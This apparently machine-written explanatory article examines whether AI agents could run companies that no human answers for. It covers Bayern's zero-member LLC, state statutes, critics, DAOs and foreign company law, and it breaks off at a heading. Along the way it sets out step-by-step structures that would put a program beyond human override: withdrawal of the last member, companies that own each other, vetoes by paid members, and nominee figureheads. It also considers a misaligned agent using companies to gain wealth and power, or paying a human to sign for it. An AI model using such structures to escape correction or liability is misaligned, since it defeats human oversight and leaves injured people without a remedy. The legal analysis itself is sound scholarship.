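# Could AI agents operate through companies that no human answers for?

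## Companies, owners and AI agents: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as paying a bill or signing a contract, without a human approving each step. A company is a legal entity that holds money and makes contracts in its own name. Some legal scholars, including Florida State University law professor Shawn Bayern, argue that US law already allows an agent to control a company that has no human owner or manager. According to ALI's *'Autonomous Organizations' by Shawn Bayern* (2021), a notice of his book from the American Law Institute, existing business law can give software of any kind legal personhood or a close substitute. Whether Bayern is right matters to anyone who trades with such a company or is harmed by it, because owners do not normally pay a company's debts, and this company would have no owners.

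The argument centers on the limited liability company (LLC), a type of company formed under US state law. Its owners govern it largely by private agreement.

### One small company

Suppose Ruth sells printed maps online and sets up an LLC to run the business in Delaware, the state whose company law many American businesses choose. She signs a short certificate and files it with Delaware's Secretary of State. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires the certificate to give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of a registered agent, the person or firm that will receive legal papers for the company. The certificate does not have to name Ruth. Once it is on file, Ruth's Maps LLC is a legal entity separate from her until the certificate is cancelled.

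From that day the company, not Ruth, owns the printer and the money in the business account. When the company orders paper, the supplier's contract is with the company. If the paper never arrives, the company can sue in its own name, and if the company does not pay, the supplier can sue it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a model statute that state-appointed lawyers drafted for the states to adopt, the owners' private agreement cannot change the company's capacity to sue and be sued. The separation also protects the company from Ruth's personal debts. If she runs up credit card debt at home, her creditors ordinarily cannot take the printer.

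Ruth is the company's only member, LLC law's term for an owner. She can run the business herself or name a manager, who may be an outsider. Members and managers don't have to be human. The model statute and the Delaware Code both require each to be a "person", but they define that word to include partnerships, trusts, corporations and other LLCs, so one company can own another and a third can manage it. Neither definition mentions software, though each ends with a catch-all for other entities.

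Ruth sets out how she wants the company to work in its operating agreement, a private contract that nobody has to file. The agreement can determine who makes which decisions, who gets the profits and how a new member joins. The Uniform Law Commission explains in the comments to its model statute that even a sole owner's unwritten understanding of how the company should work counts as an operating agreement. The agreement binds the company, and it can allow amendments only if some condition is met or an outsider, typically a lender, approves. A founder can therefore write rules that later owners cannot easily undo, which matters when one of the rules is to follow a computer program.

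### What limited liability protects

Now suppose that a driver on the company's payroll hits a cyclist. A court awards the cyclist $300,000, but the company has only a van, a printer and $10,000, and no insurance. The company owes the whole sum. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023), a company's debts, whether from contracts or injuries, belong to the company alone, and nobody has to pay them merely for being a member or acting as a manager, so Ruth owes nothing. This rule is called limited liability. The company is judgment-proof, meaning that its collectible assets are too small to pay the award.

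The outcome changes if Ruth was driving. Limited liability protects her from the company's debts, but not from liability for her own bad driving. The Uniform Law Commission's comments cite a 2010 Maryland decision under which an LLC member is liable for wrongs that he or she "personally commits, inspires, or participates in". The same reasoning could one day make a person liable for carelessly releasing an AI agent, even if that person never owned the company the agent ran.

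*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) traces two practical reasons for granting the protection from the medieval guilds to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century: an entity can outlast its founders, and it limits what they stand to lose. Ruth can put $5,000 into maps without risking her house, and more people will start businesses on those terms. The cost falls unevenly on those the company owes, though. A bank can require Ruth to guarantee a loan personally, which puts her own assets back within reach, but the cyclist had no chance to negotiate any terms.

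### The people behind a company

Courts sometimes set limited liability aside through veil piercing, in which a judge treats a company and its owner as one and makes the owner pay the company's debt. Ruth would risk this if she bought her groceries from the company account, or mixed its money with hers so thoroughly that the two couldn't be separated. Skipping formal meetings would not count against her under the model statute, since informality is normal in an LLC. The tests differ from state to state, but the remedy assumes that there is an owner who can be made to pay.

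A shell company has little or no business of its own. People use shells to hold a building or a patent, to protect one venture's assets from another's risks, and sometimes to hide who controls the money. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if several entities stand in between. If Ruth's Maps LLC belonged to a holding company, and the holding company to a trust that Ruth controlled, Ruth would still be the beneficial owner. The certificate she filed in Delaware would not show any of these owners.

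A company's registered agent gives plaintiffs a place to deliver a lawsuit. In Delaware, the agent can be a resident of the state, another company or even the LLC itself, and taking the role does not make it liable for the company's debts. The Delaware Code requires the company to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person authorized to receive communications. This contact can be an employee or a designated representative, and the role does not include paying claims against the company. If the company stops providing a contact, the registered agent may resign, and the company loses its certificate if it does not find a replacement within 30 days. A company with no humans left to name could cease to exist this way if its registered agent chose to resign.

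### Software has no rights of its own

Chesterman notes that most legal systems recognize two kinds of legal person: human beings, and entities such as companies to which the law has granted rights and duties. In the United States, software is neither. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the American law on people who act for others, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent or the principal for whom an agent acts. An AI agent is therefore not currently an "agent" in the legal sense. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, wants the law to change, and points out that the Restatement's position covers only programs available "at present".

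Software can still make contracts that bind somebody. The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, covers deals that an "electronic agent" concludes without a human looking on. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained in a 2026 note to clients that a court may not refuse to enforce such a deal solely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, whose user is bound even by slips in the writing.

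A company would be useful to an agent because an agent cannot own money or enforce a contract on its own. If an agent controls Ruth's Maps LLC, the company owns the money and enforces the contracts, and the agent decides which contracts the company makes. The agent gains the use of the company's legal capacity but no rights of its own. It would have no standing to object in court if Ruth replaced it with another program or if the state dissolved the company.

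Four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) ban legal personhood for AI, and legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026) in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Utah's ban, in the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognizing AI as a legal person. Its definition of legal personhood is broad enough to cover the rights and duties of a company as well as those of a human. Tennessee's measure, which became law in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms and software from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, as summarized by the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a similar rule, which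 would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

These laws affect companies less than their wording suggests. An LLC is a legal person whoever runs it, and Alexander and Caviola observe that the bans leave open whether something that is not a person may run a corporation. Tennessee comes closest to settling this, since software presumably cannot hold a post that a Tennessee statute reserves for a "person". But the definition of "person" does not by itself stop a human or another company from holding the post and doing whatever the software recommends. A bill before the Ohio Legislature would, as introduced, void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. A company could still get around this by appointing a human figurehead, at least on the wording of that clause.

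### Four ways to put an agent in a company

Agents in commercial use in 2026 already handle a good part of what Ruth's business needs. Baker McKenzie describes agents that answer customer complaints and issue refunds on their own, schedule job interviews and evaluate the candidates, and turn a loose description into software, choosing their tools as they go. Other agents shop online. One large online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent, alleging that the agent entered password-protected parts of the site through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing. A district court temporarily barred the agent, but that order is on hold during an appeal. Criminal use has also drawn attention, and a presidential order of June 2026 directed the Department of Justice to prioritize cases of AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access other people's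 data.

How much responsibility humans keep depends on the agent's role in the company. In the most familiar arrangement, human managers use AI as a tool. For example, Ruth runs the business, and an agent reorders paper and refunds unhappy customers within limits she has set. If it orders a hundred times too much paper, the purchase probably still binds the company, and Ruth has to sort it out.

Ruth might instead keep ownership and have an AI agent manage the business. The agent sets prices, picks suppliers and hires freelancers, while Ruth reads the accounts every month and can switch it off. If a manager has to be a "person" and software is not one, the agent does the manager's work without formally being the manager. Under the model statute, if an operating agreement calls for a manager and the members appoint nobody, the position is vacant.

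The paperwork can look exactly the same when the owner is passive or nominal. Ruth may have lost interest, or she may have taken a fee to lend her name and have no idea what the company now sells. A plaintiff who traces her will find a real person with an address, but members ordinarily do not have to pay a company's debts. This arrangement needs no new legal theory, so anyone who can find someone willing to be the owner can set it up today. It gives an agent much of the freedom that an ownerless company would.

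Finally, an AI can control a company that has no owner. Ruth sets up the company, writes an operating agreement that ties its decisions to the software, and withdraws without a successor. She is then the initiator, the person who created the company and handed it over. If the law lets the company survive her departure, it becomes a memberless company. Delaware defines an LLC as having "1 or more members", so the legal technique for removing the last member is open to dispute. If it works, veil piercing loses its usual target, because the company has no current owner.

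### Three separate questions

Whether AI agents could operate through companies that no human answers for depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

Whether such a company can lawfully exist depends on the LLC statutes and how courts would read them. The filing office does not decide this. Delaware's Secretary of State files any certificate that meets the formal requirements once the fees are paid, and a person who signs on another's behalf need not show proof of authority. A company of doubtful validity could therefore start doing business long before a judge looked at it.

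Can a court make anyone pay for the harm the company does, or make the company stop? Even if a lawful company has no owner, a court might still be able to act against several people, including the initiator and the agent's developer. A California statute enacted in 2025 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Baker McKenzie also sees a wider trend toward holding the humans and entities behind an agent accountable. That is of little use to the cyclist if the only entity anyone can find is controlled by the agent and has $10,000 in the bank.

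Access to a company could also affect how hard it is to contain a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Alexander and Caviola take seriously the danger that an AI system could use legal rights, including control of companies, to accumulate wealth and political power, though they add that a powerful enough system might do this without any legal status. They also see a possible benefit. If an agent needs money and computing power for its goals, a court that could fine it or cut off its computing would have some influence over it. They are writing about AI systems as legal persons, but both arguments also apply to an agent that uses a company's bank account because it cannot have its own.

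## The argument that US law allows a company with no members

Bayern (2014) first made the argument in an essay about Bitcoin, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account, and Bayern asked what legal form a business could take if a program ran it on its own behalf. One of his examples was a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoins to restock them and checks that they have done the work. Such a program would need a company in order to own the machines or sue a supplier, and Bayern noticed that the uniform act, the model statute for LLCs, seemed to let a company continue after its last owner had left.

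Five years later Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, set out the technique in four steps. Applied to Ruth's map business, they are:

1. Ruth forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular program determines.
3. She transfers to the company the computers that run the program, along with any intellectual property rights that could restrict its use.
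4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The agreement must also provide that the company continues after she leaves, because the statute would otherwise dissolve it. Bayern calls the result a zero-member LLC and devotes a section of his 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*, to it.

If all four steps work, no human inside the company can overrule the program. Outsiders keep their usual powers, so a regulator can fine the company, a customer can sue it, and the state can move to dissolve it. The program doesn't have to be sophisticated. Bayern suggests that a cloud-storage broker or an automated escrow service would do, provided it had some way to respond to a lawsuit, since a company that fails to answer one can lose by default. Ruth could arrange this before leaving by retaining a lawyer with authority only to defend the company.

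### How an agreement gives effect to a program

The argument relies mainly on the company's operating agreement. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) gives the reason: "Agreements are isomorphic with algorithms." Two things are isomorphic if they share a structure, with each part of one matching a part of the other. A program consists of rules such as "in situation X, produce output Y". A contract can contain a matching clause, under which the company must do Y whenever the program shows X. A court that enforces the clause gives the program's output a legal consequence, even though the program has no rights or duties.

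Ordinary contracts already work this way. A borrower's interest payments may follow a published rate that neither the borrower nor the lender controls, and payroll software can raise an employee's wage on schedule without a manager's approval. Bayern's proposal extends this approach from a single contract term to every decision a company makes.

The device needs a program whose states or output other people can verify. A supplier can check that an order for paper came from the company's system, but can't check the reasoning behind it. Many AI agents may also respond differently to the same situation twice. A careful drafter would therefore tie the agreement to a recorded output, such as an order signed with the company's cryptographic key, regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

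Lauren Scholz, Bayern's colleague at Florida State, has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as precise as necessary. His answer seems right for a storage broker that can take only a few actions. It is less obviously right for an agreement that gives a general-purpose agent all of the company's decisions, although company law already lets members give a human manager almost as much discretion.

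### Ruth's steps under Minnesota law

Minnesota adopted the uniform act in 2014, so readers can check each step of the argument against a statute in force, using the text in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company* chapter.

Ruth would begin by signing articles of organization, Minnesota's name for the certificate, and paying $135. The articles must give the name and street address of every organizer, so Minnesota, unlike Delaware, puts an organizer's name on the public record, though the organizer can be another company. The company also needs a real member at some point. Until it "has or has had at least one member", it can do little except file papers, admit a member and dissolve. The words "or has had" support Bayern's argument because they keep the restriction from returning when the company's member leaves.

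Under Minnesota law, Ruth's operating agreement can govern the company's activities and the conditions for amending the agreement. This seems broad enough to cover an instruction to follow a program. Moving the computers and software into the company is not a problem.

Ruth can also leave whenever she likes. Minnesota law treats a voluntary exit as wrongful if it happens before the company terminates, and makes the person who leaves liable for any damage the exit causes the company. Ruth could probably avoid this by setting an end date for her membership in the agreement, because the list of wrongful exits does not include departures that the agreement triggers. She would still have any obligations she incurred as a member. She would also keep her right to a share of the company's payouts unless she gave it away, and whoever holds that right may later have a say in closing the company.

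Once she has gone, nobody inside the company will notice if something goes wrong. If a bookkeeper ignores the program's instructions and empties the account, the company can sue, but the program would have to spot the theft and hire a lawyer.

### The 90-day rule

Bayern's technique is of little use if the company closes soon after Ruth leaves. Minnesota dissolves an LLC after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If Ruth's agreement cannot override that rule, the company can operate for only three months after she leaves.

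The argument that an operating agreement can override the 90-day rule depends on a different section of the act, which lists eleven things such an agreement may not do. For example, it may not change a court's power to dissolve the company for fraud or waive the duty to wind up after dissolution. The list covers the court-ordered dissolutions that appear beside the 90-day rule in the statute, but not the 90-day rule itself. Bayern therefore reads the 90-day limit as a default rule, meaning one that the parties can replace.

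Bayern conceded in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight, but by 2019 had better evidence that it was deliberate, from an official comment to the uniform act's 2013 revision. According to the comment, the whole dissolution section consists of default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. The comment does not bind judges, and it accompanies a later revision than the one whose numbering Minnesota follows. But it was written by the body that drafted the rule, which makes an oversight seem unlikely.

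Matthew Scherer, the critic to whom most of the 2019 essay responds, argued that an agreement cannot decide when a company must dissolve. The uniform act lets an agreement override the statute only on certain subjects: relations among the members and with the company, the rights and duties of managers, the company's activities, and amendment. The list does not mention dissolution. Bayern replies that the company's "activities" are broad enough to include its continued existence. A better answer is that the act's list of prohibitions forbids agreements from changing court-ordered dissolution. The drafters would have had no reason to include that prohibition if agreements could never change the rules on dissolution.

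On the wording alone, Bayern has the stronger case that Ruth can alter the 90-day period, but it is less certain that she can abolish it. Bayern's 2014 example of a memberless company was a family LLC whose last parent dies, after which the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. It makes sense for a rule to allow such a gap and let families lengthen it, but that doesn't mean the drafters intended the gap to last forever. The Minnesota statute has special provisions for companies that have not yet admitted a member and for dissolved companies that have none left, but none for running a memberless business indefinitely. A judge who wanted to reject Ruth's clause could begin with that omission.

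The act's safeguards would also work badly in such a company. An agreement cannot remove a court's power to dissolve an LLC for fraud or illegality, but in Minnesota only a member can request that order, so a company with no members would have nobody to request it. The attorney general could still seek dissolution under a separate power.

If Ruth's clause failed, the company would dissolve on the ninetieth day but continue to exist in order to wind up, which means paying its debts, closing its business and distributing what remains. Bayern points out that this can take years, and that people who were never members may carry it out under contracts that bind them to follow the program. Minnesota's statute leaves less room for that than he suggests. The company must wind up, its business may continue as a going concern only for "a reasonable time", and the last member's legal representative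 is first in line to run the process. If nobody does, holders of rights to payouts can ask a court to step in. Creditors cannot make that particular request, so a company that nobody was watching might go on trading.

### Wyoming, Delaware and other states

The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act* (2021) contains the same 90-day rule and also omits it from the list of prohibitions. Wyoming's law suits Bayern's technique better than Minnesota's in several respects. A voluntary exit is not wrongful unless the agreement forbids it. The agreement may govern "all other aspects of the management" of the company, which is broader than Minnesota's wording. Minnesota bars most agreements that restrict the statutory rights of outsiders, while Wyoming has left that entry blank in its own list.

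Other parts of the Wyoming act would make a memberless company easier to close. A former member can ask a court to dissolve the company if those in control act illegally or fraudulently, and the agreement cannot take away the court's power to do so. Ruth could therefore later ask a court to dissolve the company she had released, at least if the judge would count the program among those in control. The secretary of state can also declare a company defunct, after sixty days' notice, if it fails to answer a valid subpoena, or if nobody can deliver legal papers to it and the public interest favors closing it.

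Under Delaware's act, by contrast, a company dissolves as soon as it has no members, unless a new one joins within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. The new member then counts as a member from the moment the last one left. The agreement can lengthen the period, but the exception still requires somebody to join. A drafter might provide for a new member to join in a thousand years. Delaware's policy of giving "the maximum effect" to freedom of contract, which Bayern cites, could support such a term, but the state's definition of an LLC as having "1 or more members" weighs against it. Delaware looks less promising than Wyoming for a founder who wants to try the technique.

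Bayern considers Virginia the clearest example in support of this argument. Virginia allows an LLC to form without members, and its statute sets no default deadline for replacing the last member. North Carolina once required "one or more initial members" and then dropped the requirement. The uniform act also allows companies to form without members, and Bayern cites one of its drafters to show that this was deliberate. These provisions exist mainly for shelf companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. They show that a memberless LLC isn't a contradiction in terms, but not that it can run a business. In Minnesota, a shelf company that has never had a member plainly can't.

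Bayern's argument has to hold in only one state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal structure is governed by the law of the place where it was formed, even when it does business elsewhere. A company formed in Wyoming with no members could therefore ordinarily operate in Minnesota without adding any. Founders can choose the state with the most permissive laws, and the law professor Lynn LoPucki expects jurisdictions to compete for their business.

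### Would a court go along with it?

Neither the 2014 essay nor the 2019 one cites a court ruling on a memberless company run by software. Bayern and his critics are predicting what a judge would do, and they disagree partly about how judges read statutes.

Scherer's broadest objection, as Bayern summarizes it, is that the scheme is too crazy for courts to tolerate, even if the words of the statute permit it. Judges do sometimes reject a literal reading because it leads to an absurd result, and Bayern accepts that they should, but denies that this result is absurd. One-owner companies also once looked like a loophole. In 1938, a commentator found almost no express authority for them in the statutes, but they are now routine.

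Bayern also asks how the question would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company and sue. It is hard to say what wrong the neighbors have suffered, or what the judge should do about it. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would give the seller a windfall. A busy online company might have completed millions of transactions by the time anyone objects.

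This example favors Bayern's side. A more likely plaintiff is someone like the cyclist hit by the map company's driver. The cyclist has a real injury and an unpaid award, which would give the judge a good reason to examine the company's status. Ruling against the company need not cause chaos either, because a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up, as Bayern himself insists against Scherer. Its past sales could stand, and it would have to pay what it owed and close.

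The first of Scherer's more technical arguments relies on New York's definition of an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". He concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern answers that the definition does not apply where "the context otherwise requires", and that New York's dissolution section lets a company survive without members in some circumstances. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions. The objection has little force in Minnesota and Wyoming, which define an LLC as "an entity formed under this chapter" without mentioning members.

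The uniform act treats any LLC that is not manager-managed as member-managed, so a company with no members and no manager counts as member-managed. This counts against the related argument that either members or managers must run every LLC. Wyoming gives control of a member-managed company to its members unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, and Ruth's agreement would.

It is harder to explain how the operating agreement can survive once the company has no members. The Minnesota act defines an operating agreement as the agreement "of all the members", and after Ruth's exit there are none. Bayern cites the act's 90-day clause as proof that an operating agreement can exist without members, but the clause mentions only the absence of members, not an agreement. Other provisions support his argument better. The agreement binds the company whether or not the company has assented to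 it, and it continues to govern what the company owes to members who have left. The act also lets a sole member make an operating agreement alone, so an agreement doesn't need two parties. But no provision expressly permits an agreement with no parties.

Another obstacle is that software is not a "person" and so can be neither a manager nor a legal agent. Bayern's design gets around this by leaving the post of manager empty. The company itself acts, and the agreement makes its actions conditional on the program's output. In the terms of the Restatement of Agency, the program is an instrument that the company uses. This reasoning is a little circular, since the company can decide to use the instrument only through the instrument itself. Minnesota also requires a "person" authorized by the company to sign the documents it files, so the program would need to hire a filing service or somebody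 else with legal capacity.

Finally, someone might change the agreement. While Ruth remains the sole member, she can by default rewrite it at will, which is why Bayern wants her to leave. Once she does, there is no one left whose consent could amend it under the default rules. Before leaving, she could also make any amendment depend on a condition that is unlikely to be met. But if no one can change the agreement, a mistake in it, or a program that has started doing harm, may be impossible to correct from within the company. Bayern acknowledges this problem and calls it dead-hand control.

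### Designs that keep a member on paper

Bayern also makes a second argument, which avoids the 90-day period. Ruth could form two companies, have each adopt an agreement to follow the program, admit each as a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would always have a member, so the 90-day period would never start. Delaware's corporation statute bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a second corporation that it controls. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and in any case neither company would need to vote.

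The text supports this design more firmly than the original design, because it does not require a court to let a private agreement override a dissolution rule. Its weakness is that the companies depend on each other. If Minnesota terminated one for missing an annual renewal, the other would presumably lose its only member, though a late filing and a $25 fee would bring the terminated company back. Forming the companies in different states would make the arrangement harder to investigate, as Bayern observes, but it would also give two states a chance to object.

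An LLC could also have many members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment. Twenty of them are paid a little more to promise to vote no on everything, so no proposal can win more than 980 votes and the program stays in charge. He calls such obstacles "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a bill. He adds that four sympathetic people could achieve much the same thing by requiring unanimity and signing a private contract not to interfere.

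Each added member is another person who can ask a court to dissolve the company. In both Minnesota and Wyoming, a judge can grant that request if the company's business is unlawful or if it can no longer practicably operate under its agreement, and the operating agreement cannot take away the judge's power. Bayern would have the members sign separate contracts promising not to sue, and notes that judges rarely order dissolution. That may be enough for four committed friends, but a group of a thousand strangers is more likely to include someone who regrets the deal and goes to court.

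The crudest option is for a founder to run a memberless company and invent a member if anybody asks, which is possible because operating agreements are private. Bayern concludes that "we probably could not prevent this structure from arising". That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the structure is lawful. The company would also have little security, because its status would be in doubt as soon as a lawsuit forced it to disclose the agreement.

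### Who would want such a company?

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024), Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks the problem is "more academic than real". He argues that an ownerless business is irrational because nobody can claim the wealth it creates, and investors who expect a venture to become valuable will want to own it. He thinks anyone who sets up a business without owners probably has an illicit motive, such as crime or escaping liability.

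Bayern has in mind founders who are not seeking a profit. Vending machines that need not earn a profit could charge less, and an open-source programmer might build the software for the challenge. A memberless company could also hold a fund that pays a grant to anyone who produces a computer-checked mathematical proof, with no trustee able to divert the money. These uses are plausible, but a conventional nonprofit could serve most of them. Rhee's argument suggests that ownerless companies would be rare among honest businesses, but the exceptions may be the people he worries about. His argument also assumes that the founder is a human who hopes to get rich. An AI agent that wanted a company for its own purposes would not be deterred by the fact that no human could claim the profits, and it might pay someone to sign the papers.

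Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more welcoming in a 2023 essay in *Science*, arguing that the legal system may be readier than many people believe for entities that no human directs. They also argued that putting AI agents into a legal form could reduce bad behavior by giving others a defined target for legal action. Bayern had proposed a similar bargain in 2014. The state would grant the software a company, and in return the company would pay an annual fee, maintain a digital address for legal papers and satisfy court judgments as a condition of staying in business. Suing a named company is easier than pursuing an anonymous program, but much less useful if the company has no money.

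Rhee wants Congress to recognize an AI as a legal person that could manage an LLC or a partnership, once it has humanlike self-awareness, agency and general intelligence. He would bar AI from corporate boards, where the law already requires human directors, and from managing very large businesses. His suggested limits are $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets and 5,000 employees. Smaller firms could appoint an AI manager if they registered with a federal regulator and reported to it, set aside capital or bought insurance to cover harm the AI might cause, and allowed the other managers or members to remove the AI by majority vote.

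Rhee's proposal therefore differs from Bayern's on more than whether new legislation is needed. Rhee would make the power to remove the AI mandatory, so an operating agreement could not waive it, and only humans or legal persons other than AIs could vote to use it. A company with no members and no other managers could not meet that condition because it would have no eligible voters.

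## Other legal forms and other countries

If a court rejected the memberless LLC, a founder could try another kind of entity. Bayern thought the corporation was unsuitable because corporation statutes call for a board of directors of "natural persons", meaning humans. LoPucki (2018) disagreed in *Algorithmic Entities*, arguing that software could control most business entities in the United States and at least one type in most other countries.

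### Corporations, partnerships and trusts

Delaware's corporation statute puts a board in charge unless the statute or the corporation's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. LoPucki tested that exception by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate abolished the board and made BA 230 LLC the manager. Delaware accepted the certificate and later accepted an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 the state still listed the corporation as in good standing.

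The experiment is limited evidence because LoPucki was presumably in charge of the LLC, and acceptance by Delaware's filing office does not make a company valid. No judge has had to decide whether this one was lawful.

To remove humans altogether, LoPucki proposes a pair of corporations, each managed by the other instead of a board. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, the parent issues none, and one program directs both. Ruth or her creditors might still claim the parent and remove the program, because a few courts have treated the people who set up a corporation as its owners when it never issued stock. To prevent this, LoPucki would have another company set up the pair, renounce any claim to them and dissolve.

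Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, which lets shareholders agree to abolish the board. A sole shareholder can do so alone, and that shareholder can be an LLC. Partnerships are simpler. They need two partners, both of which can be companies, and the partnership agreement can leave every decision to a program.

All these designs need a second entity to act as shareholder, manager or partner. If a human owns that entity, a human still has the final say. The only ways to remove the last human are a circle of companies or a memberless LLC at the top, so the designs are no more secure than those two arrangements.

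In a trust, a trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that Delaware also offers a statutory trust, which is a separate legal entity. It must have a trustee, but the trustee can be a company based in Delaware. American charities that call themselves foundations are usually trusts or nonprofit corporations, and nonprofit statutes typically require human directors. Trusts and charities also get more supervision than LLCs, because beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects them and state attorneys general oversee charities.

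### Organizations governed by blockchain software

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its rules for voting and spending in smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Its members usually hold tokens that carry votes. More than 19,000 DAOs existed in October 2023, with over $17 billion between them, according to figures cited in Blaszczyk's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*.

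If a DAO never registers as a company, a court may treat its members as partners in a general partnership, each liable for its debts. Miller and Green's *Beyond a Reasonable DAOubt* describes a lawsuit filed against bZx DAO after hackers stole $55 million in cryptocurrency. The plaintiffs argued that the token holders were partners, and in 2023 a federal court in California accepted that they could be.

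Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee passed statutes between 2018 and 2022 that let DAOs register as LLCs. In some respects these statutes are stricter than ordinary LLC law, so they are not necessarily the natural choice for a company run by an AI agent.

In Wyoming, a DAO's articles must state how far software manages the company, and the code must be updatable. Blaszczyk reports that the company dissolves if it does nothing for a year or if no natural person controls it any longer. The second condition would defeat Ruth's plan, but it applies only to DAOs, and she could form an ordinary Wyoming LLC instead.

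Tennessee lets founders choose between management by members and management by smart contract. At least one member must sign the articles, and the smart contract must be amendable. It is unclear how little the members may do after that. Vermont requires a DAO to describe its purpose, its degree of decentralization and its procedures for responding to security breaches. Blaszczyk reads the statute as requiring human involvement through an "administrative member".

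In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, a legal form for DAOs that do not aim to make a profit. It must have at least 100 members, which can include companies. It is a poor fit for a founder who wants nobody to be able to overrule the program, because those members can vote.

The Marshall Islands has recognized decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) as legal persons under a 2022 act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. The legal person is the organization, not its software. Recognition does not settle whether a DAO could keep operating with no humans in it.

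### British, German and Swiss law

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, applies Bayern's idea to British, German and Swiss law as it stood in 2017. In all three countries, an ordinary company needs a human director or officer. A British company must have at least one human director, and only humans may direct a German GmbH (the equivalent of an LLC). A Swiss company needs a human director or managing officer, who may leave daily decisions to software but might then be liable for them.

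German lawyers have debated the memberless company, which they call a *Kein-Mann-GmbH* or "no-man company", since 1915. It can arise by accident, such as when a company inherits the shares of its only owner. The prevailing view is that it may exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections to letting it continue is that nobody is left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could make them. The company would still need a human director.

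Bayern and colleagues say that the sole member of a GmbH must be human, while LoPucki says that it can be another company. The German statute refers only to "one person or several persons", which fits LoPucki's reading better.

Britain's limited liability partnership (LLP) places fewer limits on control by software. It needs two members, but both can be companies. It has no board, and the members' agreement is private. Two companies could therefore form an LLP and agree that it will act as a program determines. Bayern and colleagues also consider having both members leave at once. British law does not automatically close an LLP that has no members, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. Nobody would be left to approve its accounts, so the registrar might also eventually strike it off.

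A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a government authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose must also benefit somebody other than the software.

Requiring a human director achieves less if the director just follows someone else's instructions. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and do as they are told. Two people each held more than 4,000 directorships, and one sample contract requires the nominee to act only on the owner's written instructions and to resign within seven days of being asked. Directors everywhere have a legal duty to use their own judgment, but LoPucki doubts that this restrains nominees much in practice. Even so, a human director gives a court somebody to question and perhaps to punish. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) builds on this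 kind of arrangement by proposing that an AI direct a European limited company's operations while human-controlled entities keep the liability.

The table shows where each form requires a human. The European entries describe the law in 2017, as LoPucki and Bayern et al. analyzed it.

| Legal form | Must a human be a member or owner? | Must a human be a director, manager or administrator? |
|---|---|---|
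| Delaware corporation | No | Yes by default, but LoPucki argues that the certificate can replace the board with a company |
| Model Act corporation | No, a company can own it | Yes by default, but shareholders can abolish the board |
| US partnership | No, both partners can be companies | No |
| Delaware statutory trust | No | No, a company can be the trustee |
| US nonprofit corporation | No | Usually |
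| Wyoming DAO LLC | A human must have control, or the company dissolves | No separate manager needed |
| Tennessee DAO LLC | Needs a member, presumably human or company | No, a smart contract can manage it |
| Vermont blockchain LLC | Human involvement needed | Yes, on Blaszczyk's reading |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (2024) | No, but it needs 100 members | No |
| Marshall Islands DAO | Unclear | Unclear |
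| British company | No, a company can own it | Yes, at least one director |
| British LLP | No, both members can be companies | No |
| German GmbH | Disputed; a gap with no members is probably temporary | Yes |
| Swiss corporation or LLC | No, but it needs an owner | Yes |
| Swiss foundation | It has no members | Yes, normally three trustees |

### Why LoPucki expects regulation to fail

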